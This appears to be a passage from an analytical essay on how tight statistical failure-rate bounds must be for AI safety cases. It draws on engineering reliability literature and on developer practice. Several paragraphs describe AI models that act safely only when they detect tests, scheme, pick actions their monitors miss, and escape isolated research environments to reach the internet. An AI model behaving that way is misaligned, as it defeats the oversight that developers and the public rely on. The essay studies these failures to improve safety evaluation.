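All the bounds are non-vacuous compared with uniform guessing, but each step away from the direct test makes them looser, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say. They use the surrogate to check how much of the model's predictive ability the features preserve, which a direct test can't show. The Occam penalty isn't statistically necessary, because the calibration text fixes the pool before the held-out test. They include it as a stress test, using between 2,000 and 5,008 text samples. They chose the first sample size at which each penalised bound beat uniform guessing, so those figures don't have an exact confidence level. With 10,000 samples,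 the penalised bound for GPT-2 Small falls to 10.4 bits and the unpenalised one to 8.3.

The penalty is also an odd measure of simplicity, because an explanation that uses more features can have a shorter code. The penalty depends on how many pools of the same size are possible, and there are far fewer ways to choose nearly all the features than to choose about half of them. In layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, the pool contains 72,752 of the 131,072 features, and specifying it takes about 130,000 bits. In layer 30, the pool contains 130,700 features, but specifying it takes only about 3,700 bits because it is enough to list the 372 that are missing.

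The test did find large differences between layers. For layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B, no amount of held-out text would bring the bound below the loss from uniform guessing, because the surrogate's loss and its difference from the model are too large. In the early layers, the reconstruction error grows sharply as it passes through the rest of the network. The later layers do better, but beating uniform guessing is a lenient standard. The layer-20 bound meets it with enough held-out text, even though the surrogate and the original model agree on the most likely next token only 36% of the time.

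A proof about the disagreement between the surrogate and the model would strengthen this connection. If someone could prove from the weights that the two give the same answer to every input, any statistical guarantee for the surrogate would also apply to the model, whatever the data distribution. This would combine the two kinds of guarantee without requiring code length and proof length to match. The obstacle is that bounds on the worst-case disagreement are already very loose for single layers of language models.

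Training could instead start from an algorithm that people understand and keep the network close to it. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) does this in a case study on textures. The network begins as a hand-designed algorithm, and fine-tuning may move its weights by at most a distance $R$. With $M$ training examples, the bound on the gap between true and empirical risk is proportional to $R/\sqrt M$, so halving the distance allows the same guarantee with a quarter of the examples. The paper uses this bound as a design principle and doesn't calculate a numerical certificate.

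Here the explanation acts as a starting point fixed before the data is seen, like the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound. The guarantee improves because the final weights are close to that starting point, so a pretrained network that nobody understands would give the same statistical benefit if training ended equally close to it. When the starting point is a known algorithm, much of the original explanation may also still hold after training, but showing that it does would take a separate argument about the weights.

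## How tight a bound must be for a safety case

A bound is tight enough for a safety case if it is below the failure rate people have decided to tolerate. That rate depends on how often people will use the model and how much harm each failure does, so a bound of 1% may be tight enough for one product but too loose for another.

### From a claim to a failure rate

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and other industries, from car making to healthcare, later adopted them. Engineers start by listing hazards, the possible sources of harm. They eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the others, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A designated risk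 owner then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk.

The developer of a chatbot that will answer a billion questions about medicines each year might claim that at most one answer in a million recommends a dangerous dose. That would still allow about 1,000 dangerous answers a year, and someone has to judge whether that is tolerable, perhaps by comparing it with the mistakes pharmacists make. The evidence could be a held-out test of 3 million questions with no dangerous answers, but a model that misses the target could still pass such a test up to 5% of the time. The test questions may also differ from what users ask, and the graders may have overlooked a dangerous answer. The safety case has to address all of these doubts, but the statistical bound quantifies only the chance of a lucky pass.

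In general, if people will use a model $N$ times and can tolerate $F$ failures on average, the tolerable failure rate is $F/N$. A test of $n$ trials without a failure gives a ceiling of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, so the test needs

$$n\approx\frac{3N}{F}$$

trials. To keep the expected number of failures to one, the test has to be three times as large as the whole period of use.

How tight the bound must be depends on how far the true rate is below the tolerable rate. If the tolerable rate is one in a million and the true rate is one in 10 million, a bound of ten times the true rate is tight enough. If the true rate is nine in 10 million, the bound can exceed it by only 11%.

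Meeting the tolerable rate may not be enough. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a risk owner may stop reducing a risk only when further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. Even with a good bound, the owner must still add a cheap extra safeguard if one is available.

### The price of one in a million

The held-out and training-data formulas give very different sample sizes for a ceiling of one failure in a million at 95% confidence.

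| Kind of bound | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Exact held-out bound, no failures | 3 million |
| Held-out bound by Hoeffding's inequality, no failures | 1.5 trillion |
| Training-data bound, 80-bit code, no training errors | 58 million |
| Training-data bound, one-gigabyte code, no training errors | 5.5 quadrillion |

The two held-out rows describe the same test, and the gap between them comes entirely from the choice of inequality.

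A one-gigabyte code has 8 billion bits, enough to describe a small language model with 2 billion weights at 4 bits each. The model would have to get all 5.5 quadrillion examples right, and that is about 4,600 times the number of tokens in Amber, the 1.2-trillion-token corpus used for the LLaMA2 bounds. Even if Amber's tokens counted as independent examples and the model made no errors on them, the code could be at most about 216 kilobytes.

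The smallest adaptation that Lamb and colleagues made to a safety judge can be encoded in 80 bits. At that length, a training-data bound needs only about 20 times as many examples as a held-out test. But no method can prove that a judge's error rate is at most one in a million if the true rate is higher.

Proofs from weights are also far from this target. The cubic proof for the max-of-four networks leaves an average of 4.7% of sequences unproved, or 47,000 in a million. The networks get about 800 in a million wrong, so even an exact proof would miss the target on average.

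A model has a good chance of passing a held-out test only if its true failure rate is well below the rate the test is meant to establish. With a true rate of exactly one in a million, it would complete 3 million trials without a failure only 5% of the time. At half that rate it would pass 22% of the time, and at a tenth, 74%.

Showing that a model misses the target takes far fewer trials than showing that it meets it. Suppose the target is a failure rate of one in a million, and the model fails twice in 100,000 trials. A model that met the target would have less than a 0.5% chance of failing two or more times, so it is hard to believe that this one meets it.

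A company that serves a billion answers a year can run 3 million trials more easily than it can grade them. If experts spent five minutes on each answer, grading would take 250,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 125 people. Another model could grade the answers, but it would miss some failures. If it catches a share $c$ of them, then $n$ trials with no reported failures give a ceiling of about $3/(cn)$ on the failure rate, so a grader that catches half the failures doubles the ceiling. This correction would be small if $c$ were known, but measuring $c$ requires a collection of real failures, and a test that the model passes doesn't provide any.

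### What engineers found out about rare failures

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether available evidence could support the failure rates that some industries demand of software. The best known is civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This limit isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

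In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer's reliability. If the computer is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure must be at least 10 billion hours, which is over a million years. Even with 10,000 machines running side by side, the first failure would take at least 114 years on average.

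Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean test implies about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A test with no failures therefore gives only a 50% chance of an equally long run without failure. Applied to trials instead of hours, the formula gives a 0.3% chance that a model with 3 million failure-free trials will get through the next billion uses without failing. The test supports an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate per use, but it is almost no evidence that the model will never fail in deployment.

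A tight bound matters most for harm that must not happen even once. To keep the chance of a catastrophe over a billion uses to one in a thousand, the failure rate per use must be at most one in a trillion. Certifying that would take 3 trillion trials without a failure. Heuristic estimates from the model's weights are meant to measure rates this low without the need to observe failures, but they don't bound the true rate.

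An observer who is already confident in a system needs less evidence from testing, but that prior confidence must be justified. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual sources of such confidence, including a good track record, and found them too weak. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight safe models in a row would give only a 90% probability that the ninth is safe, even assuming that it resembles the others.

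Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. For one military control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is another long run without failures. The same applies to a language model that developers retrain each time testers find a bad answer.

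Some of these limits are looser for AI models than for flight computers. Butler and Finelli found that testers can measure very rare failures when a system receives inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests. A system that handles one input a month, with tests that take a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. A chatbot is closer to this case, since a company can run millions of conversations at once, while an agent that spends hours on each task is closer to the flight computer. Butler and Finelli add that a test must determine whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

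### When a loose bound is enough

Many claims in a safety case are modest. For example, a developer may need to show that a monitor flags at least 90% of a certain kind of planted attack. If the monitor catches all of 29 randomly chosen attacks, that supports the claim at 95% confidence. The surrogate bound of 17.36% on an image classifier's error rate would be good enough for sorting holiday photos, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, but not for reading X-rays.

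A loose bound can also help a company plan the next safeguard. If a model drafts a million letters a year and the bound is that at most 1% contain a serious mistake, reviewers should expect up to 10,000 bad letters a year. The company can then work out how many reviewers to hire and whether the model saves any work.

Other industries set their targets according to the risk. Feakins and colleagues describe safety integrity levels, which are assigned to a system through a risk assessment before anyone decides how to meet them. In a widely used standard for electronic systems, the strictest level for continuously operating functions requires a dangerous failure rate below one in 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. The next level down takes a tenth as many hours. Feakins and colleagues see a possible counterpart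 in the levels that AI developers set for themselves, though these specify which capabilities call for safeguards rather than what failure rate is tolerable.

### Whether failure rates multiply

Other safeguards allow a looser bound on the model only if someone knows how often the model and the safeguards fail together. Suppose a model attempts a harmful action in at most 1% of tasks, and a monitor misses at most 5% of harmful actions. Multiplying the two gives a ceiling of 0.05% for undetected harm. The multiplication is valid if the 5% describes the model's own harmful actions. But if testers measured the 5% on attacks they wrote themselves, the monitor might still miss every harmful action this model takes, and the proved ceiling remains 1%.

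OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes layers of defence that would all have to fail for an incident to occur. The layers protect less if the same circumstances can defeat several of them. Butler and Finelli analysed a system of three programs that vote, which fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each program errs once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the system runs once a second, it fails about once in 100 million hours. Without the independence assumption, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

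Safeguards developed separately don't necessarily fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two safeguards fails on a random half of these and on no others. Each then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Both fail on 2,500 inputs in a million, whereas multiplying their failure rates would give 25.

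Butler and Finelli describe a test in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI safeguards have further reasons to fail together. A monitor built from the same base model as the agent it watches may share its blind spots, and an agent trying to avoid detection would choose actions that the monitor misses.

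Testing the second safeguard on real failures of the first avoids the assumption, but it saves almost no work. Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 tasks, and we want to show that the monitor misses at most 5% of these failures. That takes 59 failures, all caught, and the model needs about 590,000 tasks to produce them. Together, the two rates give one undetected failure in 200,000 tasks, which takes about 600,000 tasks to test directly on the combined system. Artificial failures take much less work to collect, but the safety case then needs evidence that they are no easier for the monitor to catch than real ones.

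### What more data cannot repair

A failure-rate ceiling of one in a million applies only to inputs drawn the same way as those in the test. If one question in a thousand comes from a new kind of user, and the model fails on all of these, its failure rate is at least 1,000 in a million, however large the original test was.

A change in how common the inputs are weakens the guarantee less. If no input becomes more than $K$ times as common as in the test, the failure rate can rise at most $K$-fold. A developer who wants to allow for a tenfold change can run 30 million trials instead of 3 million. But no finite $K$ covers an input that could never have appeared in the test. The change can also be hard to anticipate. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system was far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one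 site from tests at another.

Attackers change the mix of inputs, so a bound on the average failure rate does not limit how often they can make the model fail. Someone who finds one failing prompt can send it repeatedly and get a failure rate of 100%. The sampling tools that Levy and Perl use treat failures as natural accidents, as in aviation, and do not address attacks. A worst-case bound does cover attacks, but only those that use inputs inside its region.

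Test results can also fail to represent real use because the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose it acts safely whenever it detects signs of a test, but harmfully in one real task out of a hundred. Three billion clean trials would then show only that it recognises tests reliably. This difference in behaviour is an extra source of distribution shift, which grows as the model gets better at noticing signs of a test. Drawing test tasks from real use helps by removing some of those signs. Analysing the weights might also reveal the trigger, as in Hilton's 2032 example.

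OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported cutting a model's scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues mention this result and treat the remaining scheming as residual risk. Taken as a failure rate, 1% is 10,000 times as high as one in a million. The reported rate was also measured in the researchers' tests, so a model that can recognise such tests might have a higher rate elsewhere.

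The loss function may also miss the harm. A test that grades one answer at a time will pass a series of individually harmless answers that together explain how to make a poison. It may also pass every answer in a conversation where flattery slowly distorts the user's judgement. The definitions in a safety case can leave out harms too. Feakins and colleagues criticise an influential proposal that counts only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and ask whether a model with the wrong goals becomes a hazard only when the expected losses reach that size.

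A deductive proof removes sampling error, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that it still applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Bridge builders allow for such mismatches by making the bridge stronger than the calculation requires. It is often unclear what extra strength would mean for software, because software fails under particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable load.

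### The dispute over numerical certificates

Littlewood and Strigini still thought that software should have numerical targets wherever people quantify other risks. Levy and Perl make a similar argument about AI law. The European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, require or recommend that developers assess risk, but neither gives a number for acceptable risk or a method for checking it. Levy and Perl would have a public authority set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical test would then determine whether a system passes. This would separate the political question of how much harm to accept from the technical question of how often the system fails, and anybody could repeat the test against the same published figure.

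This division of labour is sensible and doesn't depend on their choice of tools. Their best evidence for the tools comes from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only 300 neurons, where the estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. If that means one percentage point, the method couldn't distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in 200.

They also cite aviation as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable numerical thresholds, and report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to software certified under its standard, DO-178. But DO-178 mainly controls how companies specify, write and check the software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, aviation's one-in-a-billion limit excluded software faults. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for setting numerical targets than for using a statistical test to prove that software meets them.

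In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification within that model. Such a certificate could cover harm in the world as well as wrong outputs. Littlewood and Strigini's objection about formal descriptions would also apply, because the proof would be useful only if the mathematical model described people, institutions and other computers well enough.

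The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international agenda from 2025, includes safety cases. Feakins and colleagues trace its definition of a safety case partly to work that describes one as showing that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm. "Unlikely" is a claim about probability, so someone has to say how unlikely, even if only as a rough range.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will transfer to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They expect formal methods to be hard to apply, since engineers have long questioned how practical these are even for modest software. The very loose worst-case bounds for single layers of language models support this view. Their doubts apply less to bounds from held-out data, because the number of samples they need doesn't depend on the network's complexity.

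Their objection to relying on final tests is stronger. Aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and testing is only one part of the argument. Many safety cases for AI instead rest on the developer having looked for problems in the finished model and found none. Even a tight held-out bound is evidence of this kind. It gives no reason to expect the model to stay safe when conditions change, whereas a good account of its design might. But a developer also needs to show that the design decisions worked, and a measured failure rate is one of the clearest ways to do so.

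Feakins and colleagues also raise a problem with calculating risk as probability times severity. If a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes the risk infinite, and a statistical upper bound on the probability is never zero. They turn instead to the principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, under which a risk owner can accept what remains. For such risks, a bound can inform the risk owner's decision but isn't enough to settle it.

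Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry instead that a safety case may be coherent even though nobody responsible understands it. A well-made case used to show that its writers understood the system, but deadlines are getting shorter and AI is writing more of the documents. The researchers propose that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding, for example by explaining the argument, predicting what the system will do and revising their view when challenged. So far they have tried the approach on two scenarios and haven't tested whether the assessments work on real decision-makers.

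A safety case can still use a numerical bound, but it should present the bound together with its assumptions. Barrett and colleagues ask for a list of the simplifications an argument relies on, with reasons for thinking each one true enough for the decision. For a held-out bound, the list would include the assumptions that the trials are independent, the inputs are unchanged and the grader is reliable. A risk owner who knows only the final figure can't tell which of these would matter most if it were false.

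### What developers rely on now

OpenAI has begun to use the language of safety cases for training as well as for release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for structured safety documents before any further frontier training by reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

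OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the safeguards in three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, models train in isolated computing environments without live internet access, and teams of models try to break out of these environments. Monitors track all activity by the most capable models. Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Outside parties also test the most capable models before public release.

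None of the measures that EconoTimes reports is a proven upper bound on a failure rate. The only performance figure is that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, which limits how much harm a failure can do but not how often failures occur. The escape tests are useful because they target weaknesses that random trials would rarely hit. But finding no weaknesses in targeted tests doesn't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how a real escape attempt would compare with those tested.

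Recent incidents show why OpenAI uses several barriers. One in July 2026, involving the AI company Hugging Face, showed that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitors, the second barrier, caught this after the first had failed, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. One catch in one trial is very weak statistical evidence, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with a monitor that misses 95% of escapes. The record also leaves out any escape that the monitors missed and nobody else found. EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped from testing environments, but that count doesn't give a failure rate either without the number of test runs.

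The release standard in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was likewise a matter of judgement. OpenAI could not release a model with dangerous capabilities until the associated risks were "sufficiently minimized", and its leadership decided when that was the case, on the advice of an internal safety group. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

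Other developers' arguments have a similar basis. Feakins and colleagues found that the vast majority of published analyses for frontier AI safety cases are qualitative. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, but Barrett and colleagues report that developers don't currently supply safety cases to the customers who buy their models. A robotics company that builds on such a model would have to produce its own evidence about a component it can't inspect.

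Common standards could eventually set numerical targets. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. The institute wants to work with AI companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on the companies.
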